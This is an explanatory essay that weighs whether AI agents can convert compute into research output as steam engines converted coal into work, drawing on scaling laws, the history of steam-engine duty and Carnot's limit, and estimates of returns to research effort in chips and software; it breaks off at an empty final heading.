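# Whether AI can convert computation into research output as engines converted fuel into work

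## The claim that computation can be turned into research

A language model is a computer program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce new text, including code and mathematics, in response to a request. Developers now connect these models to tools, such as a code editor, a search engine or a simulation program, and run them in a loop, so that one instruction can start hours of work. The resulting system is usually called an agent. Agents need computation, or "compute", which people in the field measure in arithmetic operations, chip-hours, dollars or tokens. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word.

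Some forecasters expect research to come to depend on computation as motion came to depend on coal after the steam engine. If they are right, a laboratory or government could get more discoveries by paying for more computation. Jack Clark, in *Import AI 458*, the printed version of a lecture he gave at Oxford on 20 May 2026, expects scientific activity to relate directly to spending on computation and energy. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so he sees the technology up close and also has a stake in its success. He refers to activity, which is easier to pay for than research output, meaning new results that hold up when checked and prove useful.

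To get from agents to output, the argument needs all of the following:

- AI systems can do research tasks.
- Anyone who pays for the compute can copy these systems and keep them running.
- More compute gives more results, or better ones.
- The results are worth having.
- Nothing else that research needs runs short first.

Few critics reject the whole list. Most accept several of the premises and deny one, and they do not all deny the same one.

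### Research tasks and copies

Sakana AI, a Tokyo research group, built a system called The AI Scientist to carry a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper. One of the system's papers passed the first round of peer review for a leading AI conference, according to The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* (2026). Almost a third of the human-written papers failed that round, so the standard was real but modest. The field also suited the system, since machine-learning experiments usually run entirely on a computer.

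*AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of such systems, finds them strong at work that a computer can execute and score immediately, but weak at choosing problems, judging whether a result matters, deciding when to stop and placing a finding in its field. Critics of the premise about research tasks usually have these weaker areas in mind. In *AI in Science*, the economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) build a model that assumes human judgment is indispensable in at least some stages of science, particularly where data are sparse. They expect this assumption to hold for perhaps ten years and do not rule out that AI will acquire such judgment later.

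The claim that AI researchers can be copied is less controversial. In Noahpinion's *A golden age of science is coming* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith argues that if an agent can work as an autonomous researcher, building more chips and data centers means having more researchers. Human researchers take decades to train, and because the most able people tend to enter the hardest fields first, a tenfold expansion would lower their average ability. Smith cites an estimate by Ekerdt and Wu that the growth of the American research sector has already lowered average researcher ability by between 37% and 53%. Adding copies of a model would not lower the average, because every copy is equally able.

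The thousandth copy of an agent may try the same idea as the others, in which case it adds little. Smith leaves open whether many agents can solve a single problem much faster. His argument depends on agents working on many questions in parallel, which works only while there are enough good questions.

### Three uses of compute

Research uses compute in three ways, and much confusion comes from failing to distinguish them. Training produces a model. Inference runs the finished model, and more compute lets it run for longer or in more copies. Experiments are the test runs that a project needs, whether a person or an AI thought of them. In machine learning, an experiment is often a small training run, and the two uses of compute then differ only in purpose.

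Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, separate training, inference and experiment compute in their model of AI progress. Training compute raises a model's capabilities, while the other two are used to find better algorithms. They cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to the final training runs of models. They found no data on the share going to inference. This gap makes the comparison with coal harder to assess, because inference most resembles burning fuel in an existing engine. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies track the split, and judges this fairly feasible because they probably already meter their compute closely.

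Most of the firm evidence that more compute gives better results concerns training. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's performance, which they measured by how well it predicted text, depends mainly on three quantities: the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the amount of training data, and the compute used for training. Performance followed a power law in these inputs, a regularity now known as a scaling law. Agrawal and colleagues give a simplified version with compute as the only input:

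P = C^μ

Here P is performance, C is compute and μ is a fixed exponent. If μ were 0.3 (a number chosen only for illustration), each doubling of performance would require ten times as much compute, so quadrupling it would require a hundred times as much. Performance can still rise exponentially over time, but only while compute does too, and spending will also rise unless the price of compute falls as fast as its use grows.

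Clark makes a claim of this kind when he argues that AI performance grows "somewhat predictably" with compute and data. He illustrates it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on more than 40 benchmarks. The pattern holds from one model to the next, but it does not show what happens when a single model runs ten times as long. Text prediction and benchmark scores also do not measure the number of discoveries.

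Evidence about inference is newer and more limited. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret machine-learning experiments, ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in four settings that made it reason for progressively longer. In the most demanding setting, the model had to keep generating tokens between experiments until it had produced 200,000 or the current experiment had finished. Its score, which measures how much its improvements increase what a given amount of compute can achieve, rose across the four settings. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) also reports that The AI Scientist does better with more compute, as judged by an automated reviewer that the system's developers built. They checked the reviewer against conference decisions on human-written papers, which is some reassurance, but predicting acceptance does not measure whether a result is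 true or useful.

Neither result applies to experiments. An agent that reasons for longer may pick a better test, but it still has to run that test. *TasteVal* raises the possibility that strong returns to longer reasoning could keep AI research accelerating even when compute for experiments is scarce. A laboratory with plenty of chips for experiments gains little from them if no person or AI has a good idea of what to try.

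### The shape of the conversion curve

Even if more compute gives better results, the returns can vary widely. The important relation is the conversion curve, which shows how much research output is obtained for the compute spent, with the model and the task held fixed. The three hypothetical curves compared here all start from the point where one unit of compute yields one useful result.

| Compute spent | Proportional | Logarithmic | Levelling off |
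|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 3 | 4.8 |

The formulas, with x for compute, are x, 1 + log₁₀x, and 5x/(x + 4). Going from 10 units of compute to 100 adds 90 results on the proportional curve, one on the logarithmic curve, and slightly more than one on the curve that levels off, where the total can never exceed five.

All three curves rise, so finding that output increased with compute is not enough to distinguish between them. Picking the curve that looks best over a short range is also unsafe, because the curve with a ceiling is ahead of the logarithmic one at both 10 and 100 units and falls behind only at about 10,000. Four settings of one model, as in *TasteVal*, establish the direction of the trend but reveal little about its shape.

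Economists measure the steepness of such a curve at any point by its elasticity, the percentage change in output that follows a one percent change in an input. The elasticity is 1 everywhere on the proportional curve and 0.3 everywhere on the power law above, and it falls towards zero on the other two curves. These are diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of input adds less than the one before. The coal comparison, taken literally, requires an elasticity near 1. A weaker version could hold at a lower elasticity if compute became cheap enough to compensate.

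The steepness of the conversion curve depends partly on how well the system chooses what to do next. Matteo Saponati, in *what if we make research compute-bound?* (2026), argues that much of science is currently limited by missing information. Papers record the successful path and omit the failed ones, so every new group has to reconstruct what an earlier one already knew. He thinks that if agents kept the full record of a search, compute could become the limit on research, and adding more of it would then help far more directly. But he concedes that a bad research loop could use unlimited compute and produce no knowledge, for example by running experiments that cannot distinguish between competing explanations or by optimizing the wrong measure. The conversion curve would then be flat from the start.

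### What kind of invention AI is

More results are valuable only if they are good, and publication counts are a poor measure of quality. Agrawal and colleagues summarize a study by Hao and colleagues of 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times the citations. Yet the range of topics studied shrank by 4.6%, and follow-on engagement between scientists fell by 22%. The scientists chose whether to use AI, so part of the difference between the groups may reflect who adopts new tools. Still, the study gives some support to critics who accept that AI increases the volume of research but doubt that knowledge grows at the same rate.

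Those who expect the results to be valuable often appeal to the history of general-purpose technologies, which spread across most of the economy, keep improving, and prompt further inventions. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the electric dynamo, which was such a technology, with the light bulb, which was not. The light bulb raised productivity while workplaces were adopting it, but the extra growth stopped once they all had it. The dynamo did more because factory owners no longer had to drive every machine by belts from a central source of power, so they could redesign the whole building.

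The microscope represents a still stronger kind of technology, the invention of a method of invention, which makes research itself more efficient. Baily and colleagues credit the economist Zvi Griliches with an early example. He noted in 1957 that hybridization was a method for creating new varieties of corn, not just one new variety. Agrawal and colleagues combine this idea with that of a general-purpose technology and call AI a "general purpose meta-technology", meaning a widely applicable technology for developing other technologies. They give the printing press as an older example. Baily and colleagues also consider generative AI both a general-purpose technology and an invention of a method of invention, though in mid-2025 they found wide adoption by firms the hardest criterion to show.

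Even if AI belongs in both classes, its output need not be proportional to compute. Nearly all human labor needs light, so the light bulb was useful almost everywhere, but a workshop that already had enough bulbs gained nothing from buying more. A microscope makes research more productive, but a biologist with a hundred microscopes does not see a hundred times as much. The definitions concern how many people use a technology and what else they go on to invent, while the comparison with fuel requires that the same users keep getting more output as they add more compute.

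### When something else runs short

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, as coal from one mine can replace coal from another. They are complements if each is useful mainly with the other, like a boiler and water. When inputs are strong complements, the scarcest one becomes a bottleneck, and adding more of the others hardly increases output.

Suppose a project takes one day of thinking and two days of laboratory work. If AI cuts the thinking time to zero, the same laboratory can complete 50% more projects, and further gains in thinking speed add nothing. Cognitive labor accounts for about a third of GDP, and the growth economist Chad Jones, cited by Agrawal and colleagues, calculates that automating all of it without limit would also raise output by only 50%. In a related model, Jones and Christopher Tonetti find that growth eventually accelerates, but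 slowly, with output 4% above its previous path after 20 years and 19% above after 40.

These models concern the economy as a whole, and research might be less constrained. Agrawal and colleagues treat scientific productivity as the product of four terms, which cover generating questions, ideas and designs, and testing them. This assumption is generous, because a tenfold improvement in one term multiplies the total by ten even if the others don't change. But the terms for questions and ideas are probabilities, so they cannot exceed one, and a collapse in testing would sharply reduce the total. Measuring how far one input can replace another requires data, and there is little. Cunningham and colleagues describe an attempt by Whitfill and Wu to measure whether labor and experiment compute substitute for each other in AI research, but the results were inconclusive.

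Economists who expect bottlenecks therefore reject the claim that nothing else runs short, though they can accept nearly all of the argument before it. Daron Acemoglu goes further and doubts that AI will greatly change the process of science within ten years. He left such changes out when he estimated that AI would raise GDP by no more than 0.9% over that period. Because the estimate assumes that AI will not transform research in that time, critics of the coal comparison cannot use it as evidence for that view.

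Reports from working scientists fit the bottleneck view better than either extreme. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI and spending most of that time on more research. The scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a heavy demand for checking. Many of the researchers behind the survey work for Google, which sells AI, so the backlog is perhaps stronger evidence than the time savings. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that reading and writing account for over half of the average scientist's research-related messages to ChatGPT. Saving time on reading and writing helps discovery only to the extent that they were slowing it down, which they may not have been in fields that depend on physical experiments.

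Clark's own lecture contains some of the same evidence. He expects AI to advance any part of science where it can "run an experimental loop", which at first will be only a few areas, and he describes Anthropic's staff moving into a layer of people who verify what the models produce. He does not think these limits will hold AI back for long, and he rejects the idea that it is a normal technology. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known defenders of that idea, which holds that AI matters a great deal but spreads only as fast as people and institutions change how they work. Someone who accepts it can grant that agents do research tasks, and do them better with more compute, and still expect the benefits to arrive over decades. Clark can counter that his own company changed quickly. When he returned in February 2026 from a few months of leave, some colleagues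 had stopped writing code altogether and were supervising Claude instead. However, a software company that builds the model it is adopting must be one of the easiest places for such a fast change to happen.

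## Steam engines: how coal became work, and what limited it

A steam engine turns heat into motion. In the type that Thomas Newcomen built in England from 1712, burning coal boils water, and the steam fills a cylinder beneath a piston. A spray of cold water then condenses the steam, leaving a partial vacuum, and atmospheric pressure pushes the piston down. That pressure is about 15 pounds per square inch, so a piston with an area of one square foot can pull with up to 2,160 pounds of force. A beam carries the pull to a pump in the mine below.

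Newcomen's engine burned a lot of coal because the cold-water spray cooled the cylinder at every stroke, and the next charge of steam had to heat it again. James Watt, who patented his improved engine in 1769, condensed the steam in a separate vessel so the cylinder stayed hot. Engineers in Cornwall later used steam at higher pressure and shut the inlet valve early in the stroke, so the steam already in the cylinder kept pushing as it expanded.

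### Measuring the conversion

Engineers judged an engine by its "duty", the pounds of water it raised one foot for each bushel of coal. In 1769 John Smeaton, a leading engineer of the time, calculated an average duty of 5,590,000 pounds for fifteen engines at Newcastle, according to the Victorian engineering text *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine*. *Smeaton vs Watt* (Masterton, 2024) describes how he then built an experimental engine at his home and ran 130 tests on it, varying one factor at a time. His improvements raised duty by 40% or 50% over the old engines.

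The *Treatise* gives an average of 19,569,000 pounds for Watt's engines, from an account of seventeen in Cornwall in 1793. No authentic report confirms that number. Five years later, after a dispute over performance, measurements of twenty-three engines gave a considerably lower average.

From about 1811, Joel Lean and his successors published better data on the engines in Cornish mines. Their monthly reports gave each engine's coal consumption and number of strokes, which they read from a counter in a locked box. By 1840 duty in Cornwall had risen from around 20 million pounds to around 90 million.

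To turn duty into an efficiency, one has to know how much heat a bushel of coal contains. A Cornish bushel weighed about 94 pounds, and good coal releases roughly 13,500 British thermal units per pound. One such unit is equivalent to 778 foot-pounds of work. For Watt's engines of 1793, the calculation is then:

1. Heat in a bushel: 94 × 13,500 = 1,269,000 British thermal units.
2. The same heat expressed as work: 1,269,000 × 778 ≈ 987 million foot-pounds.
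3. Efficiency: 19.6 million ÷ 987 million ≈ 0.02, or 2%.

| Engines | Duty (million pounds) | Efficiency |
|---|---:|---:|
| Newcomen type, Newcastle, 1769 | 5.6 | 0.6% |
| Old atmospheric engines, Cornwall | 7.0 | 0.7% |
| The same with Smeaton's improvements | about 10 | 1% |
| Watt, Cornwall, 1793 | 19.6 | 2% |
| Cornish engines, about 1840 | about 90 | 9% |

These percentages are approximate because both bushels and coal varied. With an 84-pound bushel, which was common elsewhere, the figure for Watt's engines would be 2.2%. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2004) gives figures of a similar size, with one horsepower-hour taking about 30 pounds of coal before Watt, 12.5 pounds with Watt's engine, 5 pounds in the mid-nineteenth century and 2 pounds in the early twentieth. On the same assumption about coal, efficiency rose from 0.6% to 9%.

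Because work had a unit, Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton could charge mine owners according to results. They compared each engine with a standard of 7,037,800 pounds, the duty of the old atmospheric engines. The *Treatise* notes a later complaint that this standard ignored Smeaton's improvements. Watt's engines of 1793 did nearly 2.8 times as much work per bushel as the standard, but only about twice as much as an engine with those improvements. According to the *Treatise*, Smeaton also concluded that Watt's engines had double the duty of his own.

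### A ceiling that engineers could calculate

In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot published an argument that there is a limit to the work any engine can get from heat. An engine takes in heat at a high temperature, turns some of it into work, and releases the rest at a lower temperature. In its modern form, Carnot's limit is:

efficiency ≤ 1 − Tcold / Thot

The temperatures are in kelvins, which are degrees Celsius plus 273.

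The argument starts from an ideal engine that can run backwards, using work to move heat from the cold side to the hot side as a refrigerator does. Suppose a more efficient engine, working between the same two temperatures, drove the ideal engine backwards. It would take less heat from the hot side than the ideal engine returned there, so the two engines together would move heat from cold to hot with no outside work. Since that never happens, no engine working between those temperatures can be more efficient than the ideal one.

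Watt's engines used steam barely hotter than boiling water. If the steam is at 100 °C and the condenser at 40 °C, Carnot's formula limits efficiency to 1 − 313/373, or about 16%. The engines of 1793 therefore achieved roughly an eighth of that limit. Some of the shortfall came from the boiler and the pumps, which the formula does not include.

Engineers could use the formula to find improvements too. Steam at higher pressure is hotter, and Crafts reports that the maximum pressure in textile mills rose from 60 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 200 in 1900. At those pressures, steam is about 150 °C and 195 °C, so with the same condenser the maximum possible efficiency rises from 26% to 33%. Engineers could also predict that replacing water with alcohol or air would not raise this limit unless the temperatures changed too. They could reject a claim of 50% efficiency between 40 °C and 195 °C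 without building the machine.

Without Carnot's limit, engineers could calculate only how much work a particular way of using steam should deliver. In *The Steam Engine Explained and Illustrated*, Dionysius Lardner estimated that a pint of water and two ounces of coal could do work equal to raising 74 tons by one foot. That is about 125 million pounds raised one foot per Cornish bushel of coal, or an efficiency of nearly 13%. This was not an upper limit, because Lardner allowed only a minimum for the work steam does as it expands. By his estimate, the Cornish engines of 1840 had little room to improve, but modern coal power stations convert around 40% of the heat in their fuel into electricity.

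Engineers made much of their progress before they had a theory to explain it. Duty rose about sixteenfold between the Newcastle engines of 1769 and the Cornish engines of 1840, while Carnot's work had little influence on practice. Nuvolari argues in *Collective invention during the British Industrial Revolution* that sharing technical knowledge among competing firms was a crucial source of innovation, with the Cornish mines as an example. According to Crafts, efforts to develop high-pressure steam grew much stronger after 1850, when the theory of heat explained why it worked. So engineers can improve a conversion without knowing its limit, provided they can measure the output.

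### More efficient engines, more coal

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient engines had increased total coal consumption. When an engine needs less coal for the same work, the work becomes cheaper and people find more uses for it. Total consumption rises if the amount of work grows by a larger factor than the coal per unit of work falls.

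Crafts's figures allow a rough check of this for Britain. Between 1830 and 1870, the capacity of British steam engines rose from 165,000 to 2,060,000 horsepower, a factor of about 12.5. Coal use per horsepower-hour fell from about 12.5 pounds to 5, a factor of 2.5. If the engines ran for the same number of hours in both years and had the typical efficiency of their time, they burned about five times as much coal in 1870 as in 1830. Economic growth also contributed to this increase, but greater efficiency clearly did not reduce the demand for coal.

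If the price of AI work falls, people may buy more computation, as Jevons observed with coal. But his observation is about how much input people buy, not how much useful output they get from the last unit. A laboratory could buy five times as much computation because each run had become cheaper, and use most of it on questions it would not previously have thought worth the money.

### Why the economic effect came late

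Nuvolari, in *Data for engineering design*, describes the Industrial Revolution as a dramatic increase in the energy that people could put to economic use, which makes the steam engine central to it. Yet steam contributed little to measured growth before 1830. Crafts estimated its contribution by adding the gains from giving workers more steam-powered equipment to the gains from cheaper steam power. By his estimate, steam raised British output per worker by only 0.01% a year between 1760 and 1800 and 0.02% between 1800 and 1830. The contribution then rose to 0.20% a year, peaked at 0.41% between 1850 and 1870, 80 to 100 years after Watt's patent, and fell to 0.31% between 1870 and 1910.

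Cost explains much of the delay. In a typical Lancashire textile mill, a horsepower of steam cost £20.40 a year in both 1800 and 1830, and water power remained competitive for many purposes. Britain did not have as much steam power as water power until 1830. The efficient Cornish engine did not solve the problem, because it had higher fixed costs, the mills needed a reliable engine, and coal was cheap in Lancashire, so saving it was worth less to mill owners there than to Cornish mine owners, who paid far more for it.

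More efficient engines made new uses possible at sea. Early steamships carried so much coal that they had little room for cargo, especially on long voyages. In 1870 the longest economical voyage was about 3,500 miles. By the 1890s ships burned much less coal and could profitably sail from Britain to the Far East. Railways mattered even more, accounting for 0.26 of the 0.41 percentage points that steam contributed at its peak. Both uses became important long after steam engines had proved useful in mines.

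Crafts's estimates do not measure how much slower growth would have been without steam. Measuring that would require guessing what people would have invested in instead. The estimates also omit spillovers, such as the larger factories that steadier power made practical. Crafts thinks including spillovers would strengthen his conclusion about timing, since they probably became important only after 1850. His small percentages are therefore better evidence that steam's effect on growth was delayed than of steam's total importance.

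Electric motors took less time, but their history shows more clearly why a new source of power may not bring gains right away. In a steam-powered factory, a central engine turned long metal shafts below the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were running, and a breakdown could stop a whole room. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how owners at first replaced only the engine with an electric motor. In the 1890s, one motor at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts.

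The larger gain came from redesigning the whole factory, and only after each machine had its own motor. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) argues that this took so long because it did not pay to replace "still serviceable manufacturing plants" designed for water and steam power (quoted in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, Pethokoukis, 2023). Architects and engineers also had to work out new designs for many kinds of factory.

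Edison opened his first central power stations in the early 1880s, but electricity supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and did not pass 50% until the 1920s (David 2000, *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*). David found that the spread of individual motors was strongly associated with the surge in manufacturing productivity between 1919 and 1929. Devine reports that output per hour of labor grew by 1.3% a year before 1919 and 3.1% a year afterwards. Output per unit of capital halved between 1879 and 1919, then rose by about half over the next ten years. Electricity may not have caused all of these gains. Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, points out that earlier research had to rely on aggregate data, which make it hard to separate electrification from other changes in the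 same years.

A laboratory that gives some of its scientists' tasks to agents, but keeps the same equipment, schedules and review procedures, is much like the Taftville mill. Research that runs entirely on computers requires less rebuilding, so the delay could be far shorter. Crafts puts the delay at about 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity, and finds that computers and communications equipment affected productivity faster than either, though three technologies are too few to establish a trend.

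### How research differs from work

The history of steam involves two conversions. Mine owners turned coal into pumped water, and they could pump about twice as much by running two identical engines and burning twice as much coal. Smeaton, Watt and the Cornish engineers turned effort and experiments into better engines. They burned coal in their tests, but burning more of it would not by itself have led Watt to the separate condenser. The claim that AI can turn computation into research compares it with the first conversion, but research is an example of the second.

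Part of the difference is that work has a unit and research has no agreed one. A foot-pound is the same for every engine, so engineers could add up the output of different engines and compare it with the coal they had burned. There is no agreed way to compare a minor theorem with a new drug, and counting papers or benchmark points doesn't provide one. The lack of a unit counts against the comparison with engines and makes the claim hard to test, because a research laboratory can't calculate an equivalent of an engine's duty. The problem is smaller in fields with a narrow, measurable goal, such as making a program run faster.

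An engine's second hour of pumping is worth as much as its first, as long as water keeps entering the mine, whereas a second proof of a known theorem is usually worth little unless it is simpler or reveals something new. AI is therefore at a disadvantage to engines when copies of an agent duplicate one another's work. Suppose a field has 100 results within reach and each agent finds one at random. The first hundred agents will find about 63 different results on average, and the next hundred will add only about 23. Agents can avoid much of this duplication by sharing what they find.

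The reuse of ideas strongly favors AI. A bushel of coal can be burned only once, but after someone has found an idea, everyone can use it without paying to find it again. Crafts calculates that the fall in the real cost of steam power between 1870 and 1910, from £7.90 to £4.00 per horsepower a year, was saving about £37.7 million a year by 1910, or 1.84% of British GDP. The saving was large because the improvements applied to more than nine million horsepower. A single discovery by an AI system could likewise repay a very large computing bill, even if most of the runs found nothing. Using an idea may still be expensive, as it was for mill owners who had to buy the better engines, and a patent can keep others from using it. Smeaton, for example, had to ask Watt and Boulton for permission to add a separate condenser to his own engines.

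Finally, heat engines have a known maximum efficiency, but nobody has derived a similar limit for research. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, but this doesn't limit the number of discoveries per bit. No known law rules out AI systems that get a thousand times as many results from the same computation. The lack of a known limit also makes progress harder to forecast. Carnot's formula shows that Watt's engines had reached about an eighth of their maximum efficiency and that hotter steam would raise that maximum. A laboratory has no similar way to calculate how much its AI system could still improve, or which change would help most.

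## Computer chips: how returns fell as research effort grew

Chip research has a simple measure of output, the number of transistors that engineers can fit on a processor. Transistors are the tiny switches a chip uses to compute, and their number has doubled about every two years since 1971, a pattern known as Moore's law. People and their equipment did this research rather than AI, but few fields show so clearly what happens when research effort grows many times over.

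### An eighteenfold rise in effort

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured the research effort behind Moore's law. They added up each year's research spending at 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, then divided the total by the average income of men with at least a bachelor's degree. This gives the number of skilled people the money could have hired, which they call the effective number of researchers. This measure includes spending on laboratory equipment and gives less weight to less able researchers, as long as firms pay them less.

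Effort rose by a factor of just over 18 between 1971 and 2014, while transistor numbers kept growing at about 35% a year. (With continuous compounding, doubling every two years means a growth rate of ln 2 ÷ 2, or about 0.35.) Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate divided by effort. If effort in 1971 is set to 1, the calculation is:

1. Research productivity in 1971: 35% ÷ 1 = 35%.
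2. Research productivity in 2014: 35% ÷ 18 ≈ 1.9%.
3. Average yearly fall: ln 18 ÷ 43 years ≈ 6.7%.

The reported decline in research productivity is 6.8% a year, because the unrounded rise in research effort was slightly more than eighteenfold. At that rate, productivity halves about every ten years, so the industry had to double its research effort each decade to keep improving chips at the same pace.

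Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity also fell almost everywhere else they looked, including in drug discovery and in research on most crop yields. Across the American economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen 41-fold. Cancer research is a partial exception, because the years of life saved per clinical trial rose until the mid-1980s before falling.

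### Harder ideas and crowded researchers

Research productivity can fall because the easy improvements are gone, or because too many people are working at once and duplicate one another's efforts. An equation that Chad Jones introduced in 1995 has a parameter for each. In the notation of Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, it is:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

The left side is the growth rate of A, the level of the technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip. I is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find as the technology improves, and λ describes crowding. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5.

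The returns to research effort, r, combine the two parameters:

1. Multiplying both sides by A^β and adding up progress over time gives A^β − A₀^β = βθ × ∫ I^λ dt, where A₀ is the starting level.
2. If effort grows at a steady rate for long enough, the starting level stops mattering, and the integral grows in proportion to S^λ, where S is all the effort spent so far.
3. A^β is then proportional to S^λ, so A is proportional to S^(λ/β).

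So r = λ/β, and each doubling of cumulative effort doubles the technology's efficiency r times. Three doublings of efficiency require 3/r doublings of cumulative effort.

| r | Total effort after one doubling of efficiency | After two | After three |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 4× | 16× | 64× |
| 1 | 2× | 4× | 8× |
| 2 | 1.4× | 2× | 2.8× |

When effort and efficiency both grow steadily, r also equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For chips that is 35 ÷ 6.8, or about 5, which is high. Research productivity still fell eighteenfold, because small reductions compounded over more than 21 doublings of transistor numbers. If λ is 1, an r of 5 means that β is 0.2, so each doubling reduced research productivity by only about 13%. Bloom and colleagues conclude that research productivity fell so fast in chips because effort grew so fast, and that ideas became harder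 to find much more slowly there than in the whole economy. Their estimate of β for the whole economy is above 3, which makes r about 0.3.

### When the technology supplies the effort

Progress in chips did not accelerate, even though r was 5. Better chips helped engineers design the next generation, but research effort grew only as fast as companies increased their budgets. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, considers what would happen if AI systems did all the research needed to make AI systems more efficient.

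Suppose A is the amount of research work an AI system can do with a given amount of compute, and the total compute, C, stays fixed. Research effort is then C × A, and the equation becomes:

growth rate of A = θ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, r is above 1 and growth speeds up as A rises. If r is below 1, A keeps rising but growth slows. Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. The next two doublings then take about 8.5 and 6 months if r = 2, 12 months each if r = 1, and 24 and 48 months if r = 0.5. With r = 2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that efficiency becomes infinite after about 41 months. No real technology would do that, so the equation must fail before then.

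The threshold of 1 depends on several assumptions, most importantly that no other input is fixed. The estimate for chips can't test that assumption, because the spending Bloom and colleagues counted included equipment and materials as well as salaries. The estimate describes what happened when companies increased all of these together, whereas an AI company might gain a million researchers but no extra compute for their experiments. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, calculate that holding experiment compute fixed could cut estimates of r for AI software by a factor of three, to below 1.

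The calculation also assumes that doubling efficiency doubles research effort. That is reasonable if efficiency means running twice as many copies of a model on the same chips, but less so if it means training a better model for the same money. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply r by two other elasticities, one for how much algorithmic efficiency raises a model's capabilities and one for how much those capabilities raise research effort. Acceleration then requires the product of all three to exceed 1.

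Growth accelerates more easily when a model includes the rest of the economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the extra research that higher output can pay for and for how research in one field helps research in another. In its simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere are enough for growth to become infinite within six years.

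### Estimates for software

Epoch AI has focused on software because it is probably the closest available proxy for AI research. Erdil and colleagues estimated r in five areas. Their best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers record both its playing strength and the number of tests they run on proposed changes. For the other four areas, they had only an average rate of progress, so they combined it with a deliberately vague starting assumption about r and measured effort by the number of people publishing papers.

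| Area | Measure of effort | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Chess (Stockfish) | Tests per day | 0.83 | about 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | Authors of papers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimization) | Authors of papers | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

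The range for chess is converted from the reported standard error of 0.15. Only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and it is less certain than it looks because Erdil and colleagues had to assume part of the rate of progress. They started from a study which found that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware, then assumed that hardware had doubled in efficiency every two years, as in Moore's law. Not all five figures measure the kind of efficiency that the feedback calculation needs. The computer vision figure is based on the compute needed for training, and the reinforcement learning figure on the amount of experience a system needs to learn.

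Epoch AI gives most weight to chess, where r is probably just below 1, but thinks it very plausible that r exceeds 1 in software generally. Forecasts using these numbers have to allow for a lot of uncertainty. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses an r of 1.25 for software and allows for about a tenfold uncertainty in the parameter for ideas becoming harder to find.

The estimate of r for chess also depends heavily on the method. The program's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, nearly three times the estimate in the table. This shortcut is reliable only when both are growing steadily, and they were not. In 2020, for example, efficiency jumped when the developers added a small neural network. For chips, transistor numbers grew much more steadily, but the r of 5 comes from the same shortcut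 and deserves some of the same caution.

Research inputs are even harder to pin down for language models. Ho and Whitfill first counted papers on language processing and got a central estimate above 1, with the whole 90% range above 1 too. But language models rely on ideas from elsewhere, including a technique called residual connections that came largely from computer vision, and papers on language processing do not capture that work. They then tried OpenAI's own inputs, with compute growing at a rate of 1.3 a year, staff at 0.85, and compute accounting for about two-thirds of research effort. With software efficiency growing at 1.1 a year, which means roughly tripling, this gives:

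r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

That is almost exactly at the threshold, so small errors in the inputs could put r on either side. For instance, if academic research grew more slowly than OpenAI's, including it would raise r. The output is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that efficiency across the whole process of developing a model improves tenfold a year, and using that instead of the tripling would raise r to 2.

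### Did research productivity really fall?

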